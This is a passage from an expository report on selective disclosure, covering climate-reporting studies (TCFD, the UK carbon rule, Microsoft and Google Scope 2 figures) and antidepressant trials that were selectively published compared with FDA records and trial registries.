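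The imbalance resembles the one in AI model cards, which cover architecture more often than safety tests, and it has similar innocent explanations. The TCFD asked all companies to report on governance and risk management, but let them judge whether most of the information on strategy and on metrics and targets was important enough to include. Companies that said little about those last two themes were thus partly following the recommendations. Emissions and targets also fit in a small table, while an account of a board committee takes several paragraphs, so measuring the amount of text will tend to show less on metrics. Some companies may also have left out how a carbon tax would affect their profits because they had never estimated it.

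France provides some evidence against these explanations. It was the only country with detailed compulsory climate-risk reporting for large financial institutions, which began in 2016, and French reports contained much more on strategy and on metrics and targets. So companies could produce this material when they had to. But the law could have made them do the analysis for the first time or publish analysis they already had. The ClimateBERT study has no record of what the companies knew, so it can't show which happened, and it too completes only the first step of the test.

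It also lacked a comparison with companies that had not endorsed the TCFD. Hejrani made that comparison for US companies from 2011 to 2023, also using language models to classify their annual reports. After 2017, supporters disclosed significantly more than non-supporters on governance, risk management and strategy, which contradicts the idea that endorsement changed nothing. Strategy is one of the themes on which Bingler and colleagues found little disclosure. The two groups did not differ significantly on metrics. Hejrani suggests that US rules already required many companies to report their emissions, which would have left less for the TCFD to add.

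In a later study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies to measure the share of each company's climate commitments that were vague, meaning that they gave no quantity or other checkable detail. Commitments grew by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Supporting the TCFD was associated with more vagueness, while being a target of Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters directly, was associated with less.

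According to the survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), several studies found that larger emitters disclose more about climate, but Bingler and colleagues also found that companies with more negative news coverage made vaguer commitments. Bad press may push a company to say more without making it say anything definite. A shareholder who asks for a particular number is harder to satisfy with general statements.

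### Whether investors learn anything from voluntary reports

The best argument for voluntary standards is that investors use the information companies disclose under them. Jody Grewal, Clarissa Hauptmann and George Serafeim found in 2021 that companies that voluntarily disclosed more of the items on SASB's lists had share prices that reflected more company-specific information and followed the market less closely. SASB's industry lists are meant to have this effect by directing companies to the few topics that matter for their value.

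Hejrani found something similar for the TCFD. When supporters increased their climate disclosure, their share prices tended to do better than expected in the three days around the filing of the annual report. There was no such link for non-supporters. Trading in supporters' shares also rose in 2018. These reactions suggest that the added disclosure contained information that was new to investors.

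However, one would also expect share prices to rise if companies were disclosing selectively and investors failed to allow for it. Participants in the laboratory experiments made that mistake when senders stayed silent. Fuller disclosure should sometimes reveal bad news and lower the price, so the direction of the reaction matters as well as its size. Companies also chose whether to support the TCFD, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that investors liked. Hejrani cites contrary evidence from Demers and colleagues, who examined the monetary values that companies gave their climate risks and opportunities in their answers to CDP. They found signs that the market did not consider these estimates credible or important enough to affect prices.

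Voluntary standards can therefore give investors useful information even if companies leave things out, much as accuracy scores helped buyers of AI when most of the available systems were good. That is a reason to keep the standards, but it doesn't settle whether companies should be free to choose among them.

### The British carbon rule

In 2013 the United Kingdom began to require listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, though not to cut them. Companies had to include direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from producing the electricity, heat, steam and cooling they bought (Scope 2). They also had to give a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales, so that a shrinking company could not present the resulting fall in emissions as an environmental success. Directors who were reckless about compliance could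 be fined.

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, used the fact that large industrial sites in the European Union already had to report their direct emissions to a public register for the EU's carbon market. Outside verifiers checked the figures, and anyone could look up a company's sites and add up their emissions, though this took work. For direct emissions from these sites, the British rule changed only the format, from scattered entries in a register to one total in a document that shareholders receive.

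Downar and colleagues also had consistent figures from the register for the years before and after the rule. They compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies from other European countries between 2009 and 2018. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other companies' emissions from the change in the British companies' emissions, which removes trends that affected both groups. They left out sites that had closed, as well as power stations, because Britain had introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in the same year as the rule.

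The British companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions fell by about 10% relative to sales, so the companies had not simply produced less. Companies with many sites, several lines of business and more of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts. The analysis gave each company equal weight, so the 8% is an average cut per company. It is a less reliable guide to the change in total tonnage, most of which came from a few very large emitters.

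Neither the companies' gross margins (the share of sales left after production costs) nor a broader measure of profit that also counted administrative costs changed significantly. With only 24 companies, though, the study could easily have missed a modest cost. In a 2020 version, Downar and colleagues estimated that emissions fell by 14–18% and production costs rose by 9%, with sales rising by almost as much. The change between versions is a reason not to rely heavily on either the 8% or the absence of a cost.

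Other estimates are higher too, including the reduction of about 16% in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019). That study used companies' reports to CDP and commercial estimates, while Downar and colleagues used verified figures, so the lower number is more trustworthy. But the register covers only sites in Europe, so it would miss production that moved elsewhere. It also covers only direct emissions, so a factory that shut its boiler and bought heat instead would appear to have cut emissions, even if its supplier burned the same fuel.

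More than two thirds of the British companies in the study had taken part in CDP before the rule. Downar and colleagues suggest that the rule may have completed an unraveling that had stopped partway. Unlike the other studies, this one has an independent record, a verified register of what each company's sites emitted. It does not pass the second step of the three-part test, because it did not examine whether the companies that had left the total out of their annual reports were the ones with the worst figures. It does provide good evidence that format matters, because companies whose direct emissions were already public reduced them after they had to print the total where investors would see it.

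### Where compulsory reporting stands

The European Union went furthest with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which took effect in 2023 and was due to make about 50,000 companies report under one set of standards. The directive requires companies to cover both their effects on the world, as GRI does, and the world's effects on their finances, as SASB and the TCFD do. This makes it harder for a company to avoid an awkward subject by reporting from only one perspective. The first large companies reported in 2025.

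In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting back the EU's sustainability reporting rules in a package known as the Omnibus. It argued that the rules burdened European business and said the changes would exempt about 80% of the companies covered. The version that EU negotiators agreed on in December 2025 went further, limiting the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The exempted companies can again choose a voluntary standard or none, unless national law requires otherwise. Companies that remain covered must have an outside auditor check their reports, but they still judge which topics are significant enough to include.

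Other countries have adopted the ISSB's 2023 standards. By mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted or used them or were finalising plans to do so. Adoption doesn't always cover the whole set. Australia made the climate standard compulsory for large companies but left the general one voluntary, so an Australian company can still choose how much to say about water or labour.

The United States has no comparable national rule in force. Its securities regulator adopted one in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. California has two laws of its own. SB 253 applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state, whether or not they are listed. It requires them to report direct emissions and those from purchased energy from 2026, and emissions from their suppliers and customers from 2027. SB 261 requires companies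 with more than $500 million in revenue to report on climate risk, following the TCFD or the ISSB. A federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025 while considering a challenge.

Unlike most of the voluntary standards, SB 261 requires a company that can't provide a recommended disclosure to explain why and say what it will do to provide it later. A reader would at least know that something was missing. SB 253 requires numbers, which are harder to replace with general statements, but companies keep some discretion because the accounting rules it relies on recognise two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

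## Two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity

Scope 2 emissions are those from producing the energy a company buys. Most companies that report them follow the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard-setter run by two non-profit organisations. Since 2015, its guidance has asked companies to report two figures side by side, as its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains.

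The location-based figure is a company's electricity use multiplied by the average emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh) of the grids where it operates. The market-based figure depends on the company's contracts with particular generators and on its renewable energy certificates, each of which gives its holder the right to claim one MWh of renewable generation. A wind farm can sell its certificates separately from its electricity, so a factory on a coal-heavy grid can claim wind power that went to other customers.

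Suppose a data centre uses 1,000,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 1,000,000 × 0.4 = 400,000 tonnes. If the owner buys certificates for 95% of that electricity, only 50,000 MWh still count under the market-based method, and the figure for the same data centre on the same grid is 50,000 × 0.4 = 20,000 tonnes.

The figure of 20,000 tonnes is based on treating the last 5% of the electricity as being as clean as the grid average. Strictly, a company should use the residual mix, which is the average for electricity that nobody has claimed. The residual mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because other buyers have already claimed much of the clean power. If it emits 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the market-based figure would be 25,000 tonnes.

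### Microsoft and Google

The gap is about as wide in practice. The figures below are in millions of tonnes and come from Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) and the *Schedule of Select Environmental Metrics* from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Company and year | Location-based | Market-based | Market-based as a share of location-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, financial year 2020 | 4.33 | 0.46 | 11% |
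| Microsoft, financial year 2024 | 9.96 | 0.26 | 3% |
| Microsoft, financial year 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 23% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 19% |

Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's location-based emissions more than doubled while its market-based emissions fell by 43%. Someone who saw only the market-based figure would have thought the company was reducing its emissions.

Microsoft includes the market-based figure in its totals, which people compare with its goal of becoming carbon negative by 2030. In 2025 this made the company look worse than usual, as its reported total emissions rose 25%, from 16.2 million tonnes to 20.3 million. Microsoft attributed the rise to more data centres and to "pausing our use of non-additional, unbundled renewable energy certificates", according to ESG Today's *Microsoft's Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. Unbundled certificates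 are sold without the electricity, and "non-additional" means that buying them did not cause anyone to generate more clean power.

Microsoft did not publish the size of each effect, but the fact sheet allows a rough estimate. If market-based emissions had stayed at 3% of the location-based figure, they would have been about 0.3 million tonnes in 2025. They were 2.7 million, so the change in purchasing probably accounts for most of the tenfold rise. This also means the very low 2024 figure depended heavily on certificates that Microsoft now describes as non-additional.

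Google leads with the market-based figure too. It announced a 2% cut in operational emissions (direct emissions plus market-based Scope 2) for 2025, when its electricity use rose by 37%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*. The figure excludes the supply chain, where emissions rose significantly. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), published the same day as Google's report, put the company's greenhouse gas emissions at a record high. Google also uses the market-based figure for its climate goals, according to ESG Dive.

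Google also gives a third, more flattering figure, saying that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable purchases for the ninth year running, according to ESG Post's *Google cuts operational emissions amid AI energy surge*. Yet its market-based emissions were 2.8 million tonnes rather than zero. This is probably because the 100% is a worldwide annual total, in which extra purchases in one region make up for a shortage in another. The market-based method counts only purchases from the same market as the electricity use.

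### What a certificate pays for

A strong argument for the market-based figure is that reporting can encourage companies to buy clean power only if the figure depends on what they buy. If companies reported only by location, a company that signed a 15-year contract to get a wind farm built would report the same emissions as a neighbour that did nothing. A company's figure could also fall just because the local utility had closed a coal plant.

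Some evidence suggests that corporate buying matters. Resources' *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards?* cites an estimate by the Clean Energy Buyers Association that corporate buyers drove as much as 41% of US investment in renewable energy between 2014 and 2024. The association's members have an interest in a high number. The estimate also concerns corporate buying in general, so it can't show whether unbundled certificates added anything.

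The case for certificates is much weaker than the case for long contracts. A long contract gives the developer of a power project a predictable income to borrow against, which can decide whether the project goes ahead. A certificate from a dam built decades ago gives the owner a little extra money for electricity it would have generated anyway. If enough buyers competed for certificates, the price might rise enough to pay for new plants, but this is unlikely while certificates are cheap and plentiful. The market-based method counts each MWh covered by either a contract or a certificate as zero emissions.

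*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) examined how certificates affected the reported progress of 115 companies with climate targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a partnership of non-profits that checks whether corporate targets fit the Paris climate agreement. Most of the reduction in Scope 2 emissions that these companies reported between 2015 and 2019 came from certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. Certificates let some companies report cuts three times as large as they otherwise could have, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds*.

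Bjørn and colleagues estimated that 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not reduce actual emissions unless the accounting changed. This projection relies on earlier research finding that certificate purchases are unlikely to lead to new generation. If certificates lead to somewhat more new generation than that research suggests, the 42% estimate is too high. The SBTi did not dispute the general problem. Accounting Today's *Companies' climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* reports that the SBTi told Bloomberg it knew of growing concern about companies using "low-impact instruments" to lower their market-based emissions.

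A later paper, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), tested stricter accounting rules on companies with such targets and found that up to half would fall behind. But a small group had replaced doubtful certificates with better ones over the years. Their progress would look better under the stricter rules, which means the current rules hide good purchasing as well as bad.

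### Matching by the hour

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has been revising its Scope 2 rules since 2022. It proposed to keep both figures but tighten the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match their purchases to their electricity use hour by hour instead of over a whole year. The clean power would also have to be deliverable, meaning it could plausibly reach the place where the company uses electricity. A data centre in Virginia could no longer claim power from a wind farm in Texas, whose grid has few links to the rest of the country.

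Hourly matching can greatly change the result. Suppose the data centre in the earlier example uses power evenly day and night, and its certificates for 950,000 MWh all come from a solar farm that generates for half the hours of the year. The data centre uses only 500,000 MWh in those hours, so the certificates for the other 450,000 MWh cannot be matched to its use. The 500,000 MWh it uses when the solar farm is not generating count at 0.4 tonnes each. Market-based emissions therefore rise from 20,000 tonnes to 200,000, even though the company has bought the same certificates.

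The proposal would exempt smaller organisations, let companies use standard consumption patterns where they lack hourly data, and protect existing long-term contracts. It would not require the power to come from new plants, a requirement some respondents considered crucial. An old dam on the right grid would still count if it ran at the right hour, so the proposal would only partly answer the objection that Bjørn and colleagues raised.

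The public consultation, which closed in January 2026, drew 1,072 responses, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Companies sent 43.5% of them. One Stop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching gave it little or no support, and that only 12% of companies were in favour. Non-profits and academics were about evenly split. Data providers were more favourable, but they might also sell more data if the rule passed. Respondents chose to take part, and many would have to pay for the change, so the 70% is a better measure of resistance than of whether the rule is sound.

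Opponents' most common worry was that a stricter rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Apple, Amazon and more than 60 other companies similarly warned in a joint statement that mandatory changes could raise electricity prices and slow investment, as *Apple, Amazon Lead 60+ Firms to Ease Global Carbon Reporting Rules* reports.

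How much a company stands to lose under the proposal depends partly on the energy contracts it already has. A company with solar contracts spread across distant grids would have to report far higher emissions. Google would have an easier time than most because in 2020 it set a goal of running on carbon-free energy around the clock, and in 2025 it began using hourly certificates that fit the proposed rule, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

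Technology companies have also tried to influence the rules from inside the process. The Financial Times saw documents showing that Amazon, Meta and Google had funded and lobbied the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and paid for research that supported their positions, according to its investigation, published in The Irish Times as *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024). Amazon and Meta belonged to a coalition with its own plan, which critics feared would let companies report numbers with little relation to their real pollution. The environmental group NRDC makes the same complaint in *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* about an offsetting approach that some large companies favour.

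Crediting companies for emissions avoided elsewhere also has an environmental rationale. A solar farm displaces more carbon on a grid full of coal plants than on one that is already clean, even if the company that pays for it has no offices nearby. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that such options could be both cheaper and more effective than hourly matching. A company might therefore argue for the rule that suits its contracts because it already believed in this approach when it signed them. Companies' positions do match their purchases, but that doesn't show which came first.

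In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board looked for a way to satisfy both camps. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) records that a large majority of members in an informal poll supported developing two separate market-based figures. One would require clean power that comes from new projects and matches the time and place of the company's electricity use. The other would allow annual matching with loose geographical limits or none. Members have yet to decide whether companies must report both. If both are optional, companies will be able to choose the more favorable figure, and will have more freedom than they did before the revision.

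The Protocol is merging its standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), plans to consult on a draft of the new rules in the second quarter of 2027 and expects to publish the final version at the end of 2028, according to GHG Protocol (2026). Until then, the 2015 guidance applies. For companies that want to start early, the Protocol advises reporting physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

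### With both figures in public

Because companies publish both figures, outsiders can challenge the headline figure. In 2025 the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused Google of using the market-based figure to "obscure real emissions", as Computer Weekly reported. Google rejected the charge, but anyone could check the location-based figure and judge the dispute. When an AI developer publishes only its best test score, critics have no comparable second figure to check.

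On the three-part test, this case has a better record than any in sustainability reporting so far. The location-based figure is calculated from electricity use and published grid averages, so a company has little room to adjust it. The difference also favours the companies, because the market-based figure is more than three quarters lower for both Microsoft and Alphabet. But neither company concealed the higher figure. At most, they gave the lower one more prominence.

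There are fairly strong innocent explanations for the prominence of the market-based figure. A company's energy buyers can change it, and the SBTi has accepted it as a measure of progress. Microsoft's conduct in 2025 also fits poorly with a search for the most flattering number. It stopped buying certificates that had kept its reported emissions low, and reported a 25% rise in its total. If it had switched to location-based Scope 2 for both years, the rise would have been about 14%. However, its total would have been 29.6 million tonnes instead of 20.3 million, which is a good reason not to switch. A strategic choice is plausible here, but the evidence doesn't show that there was one.

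Requiring both figures has not made them equally visible. Microsoft publishes its emissions data in a fact sheet separate from its main environmental report, so someone who reads only the report may never see the location-based number. The British carbon rule suggests that placement matters, since companies cut their emissions after they had to move already public figures into their annual reports. The ISSB's climate standard reverses the usual emphasis by requiring the location-based figure and information about energy contracts, but not the market-based figure, as a paper from Britain's Financial Reporting Council explains.

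The two totals also don't show what kind of clean power a company bought, or when the plants generated it. The SBTi's new standard will soon make major energy users disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, though the matching itself remains optional for now, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. The owner of the solar-powered data centre could still report 20,000 tonnes, but would have to disclose that only half of its electricity was matched with renewable generation in the same hour.

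## Antidepressant trials in journals and in regulators' files

A drug company usually describes the same clinical trial twice, to doctors in a medical journal and to a regulator. No law requires the company to write the journal article, a journal may reject it, and its authors can decide what to emphasise after seeing the results. A company that wants approval in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, with a protocol that fixes in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, it must submit the results of that planned analysis and the raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the results.

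The FDA's file therefore contains both favorable and unfavorable results, on a measure the company chose before it knew the results. Researchers who study sustainability reports rarely have anything comparable.

### What became of 74 trials

Turner, Matthews et al. (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner had previously reviewed drugs for the FDA. For the eight older drugs, his team used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched for a journal article matching each trial and, if it found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

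The FDA judged a trial positive if the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, which the protocol had named as decisive. Turner and colleagues called a trial questionable if the drug beat the placebo on several outcomes but not the primary one, or if the trial was a "failed" study, which usually means that even an established drug did no better than the placebo.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Appeared in a journal in line with the verdict | Appeared as positive despite the verdict | Never appeared |
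|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journal articles reported 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) as successes, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. Trials that the FDA judged positive were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that matched the agency's verdict.

Two of these columns depend on judgement. Few articles named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues used the first drug–placebo comparison in the results, assuming readers would think it decisive. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, and acknowledge that some of the 23 trials counted as missing had technically appeared in such articles.

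### Missing trials and rewritten ones

Publication bias, in its narrow sense, is the tendency for studies to be published or not depending on their results. It accounts for the last column of the table, but not for the 11 trials that journal articles presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's verdict. The primary outcome in each of those trials showed no significant benefit. Two of the articles gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one, and nine omitted it.

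Naming the outcome in advance is meant to stop researchers from picking the best of several measures afterwards. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring the drug. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The chance would be lower with real measures of depression, because they overlap.

Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each trial, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They analysed the published trials twice, once with the FDA's data and once with the journals', so the two mechanisms can be separated.

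| Evidence | Share of trials that look positive | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 trials, FDA data | 51% | 0.31 |
| The 51 published trials, FDA data | 73% | 0.37 |
| The same 51 trials, journal articles | 94% | 0.41 |

The difference between the first and second rows shows the effect of the missing trials, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of how the articles presented the rest. Each added about 21 percentage points to the share of positive trials. The missing trials accounted for somewhat more of the inflation in effect size, about 0.06 of the 0.10, but this split is approximate because the figures are rounded to two decimals.

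All the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) and of controlled-release paroxetine appeared in journals, so non-publication can't have inflated their results. Yet according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, their effect sizes were 10% and 11% lower, respectively, in the FDA's data than in the published articles. Requiring every trial to appear in a journal would not have removed that difference.

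All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data, and even the unpublished trials showed a small average benefit, with an effect size of 0.15. But the journals overstated the benefit. If patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the advantage over placebo is 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the full record. That difference matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects. It also misleads researchers planning new trials, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who relied on the journals' effect size of 0.41 would recruit about 43% too few people to detect the full record's 0.31.

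### The newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive (15 of 30), and journals reported all 15 as positive. Seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%) were published in a form that matched the FDA's verdict, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.) The journals overstated the average effect by 0.05 (0.29 compared with the FDA's 0.24), half the gap for the older drugs.

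The average combines sharply different results for individual drugs. Journal articles faithfully reported all four unsuccessful trials of vortioxetine and the only one of levomilnacipran, but just two of five for desvenlafaxine and none of five for vilazodone. Vilazodone's published effect was 0.28, about 75% higher than the FDA's figure of 0.16. The largest overstatement among the 12 older drugs was 69%. Selective reporting had become less common, but it could still exaggerate a drug's effect as much as before.

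Two of the desvenlafaxine trials show how a result can look better in a journal than in the regulator's file. Neither trial found a significant effect on its primary outcome, and they were published only together, in a "pooled analysis" with a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures, the effect was 0.10 and not significant, so pooling alone did not produce the published result. The article had also changed the method for handling patients who dropped out. The planned method treated a patient's last recorded score as the final one, while the article used a statistical model to allow for the missing scores. Many statisticians prefer the second approach, so the choice is defensible, but the switch made the pooled result significant. The article reported the separate results on the fifth page of its results section and not in the abstract.

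In one analysis in the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The inflation disappeared, and the effect size was 0.33 in both the journals and the FDA's files. This offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so the restriction excludes many of the unfavorable results that a company might want to hide.

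The cause of the improvement is uncertain. In the time between the two groups of drugs, journal editors and then US law began to require public registration of trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but they add that lawsuits, published exposés and a public scorecard for drug companies might have achieved much the same. Their list of trials gives some support to registration, since all eight unsuccessful trials with a registry number reached a journal in some form, compared with one of the seven without a number. However, the trials without a number may be older, from a time when there was less scrutiny. The improvement also did not reach every company, and with only four drugs, one company's policy can change the total a great deal.

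Reporting bias may also be unusually severe for antidepressants. Half of their trials fail, which leaves many unfavorable results to hide, and Turner's earlier work on drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less bias.

### Sponsors or journals

In 2008 Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. Several facts make it hard to put most of the blame on editors, though editors have a reason to prefer positive results, which attract more readers.

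Journals accepted vortioxetine's four unsuccessful trials, so a negative antidepressant trial was publishable by the 2010s. Rejection by editors also can't explain why a published article omits its trial's primary outcome. The people who ran the trial had the protocol, which a journal's reviewers often lacked. In at least one case the company plainly knew of the missing result, since employees of desvenlafaxine's manufacturer cited an unpublished trial in a review article as "data on file".

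Companies' press releases are better evidence because no journal editor handles them. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Some omissions are to be expected, since a press release is short and a typical letter gave 11 reasons, but brevity is a poor excuse for omitting the most serious ones. In seven letters the FDA cited higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases disclosed this, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

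On the three-part test, the antidepressant trials are a stronger case than any in sustainability reporting. The independent record is nearly complete, covering every trial that the companies registered in support of approval. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* also points out that the review process leaves less room for manipulating the analysis. The gap consistently favours the companies, with the journals showing a larger effect than the FDA's data for each of the 12 older drugs. If the discrepancies were errors, equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 12 favouring the drug would be 1 in 4,096.

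Innocent explanations don't account well for the unpublished trials. Cost can't explain much, because the companies had already paid for the trials and written up the results for the FDA. Size can't either, because the unpublished trials had a median of 146 patients, against 153 for the published ones. Some may have been flawed, and a trial in which an established drug also fails provides little evidence about the new one. But the link between a trial's result and its publication remained significant when Turner and colleagues excluded the questionable trials, which included such studies. They argue that a company with a good reason not to publish should state it publicly, out of fairness to the patients who took the risk.

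The evidence shows that trial results determined what companies and journals showed doctors, and that companies did at least a large part of the selecting. It does not show what anyone was thinking, and some researchers may have sincerely believed in the analysis they published. An investigator would need a company's internal correspondence to show that a particular manager meant to deceive.

### What regulators now publish

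The FDA puts its medical and statistical reviews of approved drugs online, so anyone can now repeat Turner's comparison without a freedom of information request. But one of the agency's own regulations bars it from disclosing that an application exists before approval, according to Jungman (2025). A company could receive a complete response letter rejecting its drug, fix the problems and reapply without the public hearing of it. As in Dye's model, the company could safely stay silent because outsiders didn't know there was anything to disclose.

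In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters. All of them concerned drugs that it later approved, and most were already public, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The bigger change came that September, when the agency released 89 more, including letters about unapproved drugs, and promised to publish new ones promptly. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reported that many of the letters were heavily redacted.

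The FDA has not kept this promise consistently. It stopped publishing the letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company for a bigger say in the process and fuller redaction of confidential information. It posted 14 more in July, days after confirming the pause (Fierce Biotech, 2026). In October it restated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026), but by 12 November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Some letters still become public. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) discussed two that companies had received later in November.

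Company resistance is only part of the difficulty. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and decided against publishing the letters, later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them. The legal basis for publishing them is also weak, and in July 2026 the government was preparing a rule to strengthen it, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026).

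Publishing the letters may already have changed what companies say. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts said that companies had become more forthcoming about rejections since the releases began. This is plausible because a misleading press release is riskier when the letter itself may soon appear. But it is the analysts' impression, and repeating the 2015 comparison would test it better.

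The European Medicines Agency goes further by publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, with redactions, so outsiders can read the detailed account of each trial as well as the regulator's opinion of it. The agency suspended this policy in 2018 and resumed it in September 2023, at first mainly for drugs with new active substances. It aims to publish the reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion, according to Mondaq. Since April 2025 the policy has also covered major changes to existing drugs, such as new uses, and it includes applications that the agency refused or the company withdrew, as Kirkegaard (2025) explains.

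Both agencies have approval files only for drugs that companies have applied to sell. If a company abandons a drug after a trial with poor results, there is no application to publish. Turner's comparisons also cover only trials run before approval, so they can't show how faithfully companies report trials run once a drug is on sale.

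## Trial registries, missing results and switched outcomes

The sponsor of a trial (the organisation that starts and controls it) should register the trial before it begins, by recording it and its planned measures in a public database. A trial registry can therefore cover drugs that a company later abandons, unlike the FDA's approval files.

### What registration makes public

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, is the largest in the world. Each entry gives a trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status and eligibility rules, as Kaplan and Irvin (2015) explain in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Entries also name the primary and secondary outcomes. Sponsors can change these outcomes later, but the registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can check what the sponsor planned when the trial began, what changed and when.

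Registration also lets readers know that the trial exists, which removes much of the uncertainty that allows firms to withhold bad news in Dye's model. Once a registered trial has ended, readers know that its sponsor probably has a result, and they can count missing results without a freedom of information request. But they can't tell from an entry without results whether the missing result was bad.

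### From a journal rule to a federal law

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Compliance was incomplete, and scandals over withheld results continued. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit accusing it of suppressing results that linked its antidepressant paroxetine to suicidal thoughts in children, according to Sim and Detmer's *Beyond Trial Registration* (2005).

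In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading medical journals, stopped considering unregistered trials for publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, call this the main reason registration spread. The rule only affects sponsors who want a journal article, so a sponsor who would rather keep a trial hidden can ignore it. It also requires a public plan but not public results.

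The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) went further by requiring sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant has the final check for the primary outcome. For ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered, so outsiders couldn't reliably tell who was breaking it. The government settled most of these disagreements in a regulation called the Final Rule, which took effect in 2017. The rule's criteria for which trials are covered match fields in the registry, and it lets the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. The first trials under the new rule had to report in January 2018.

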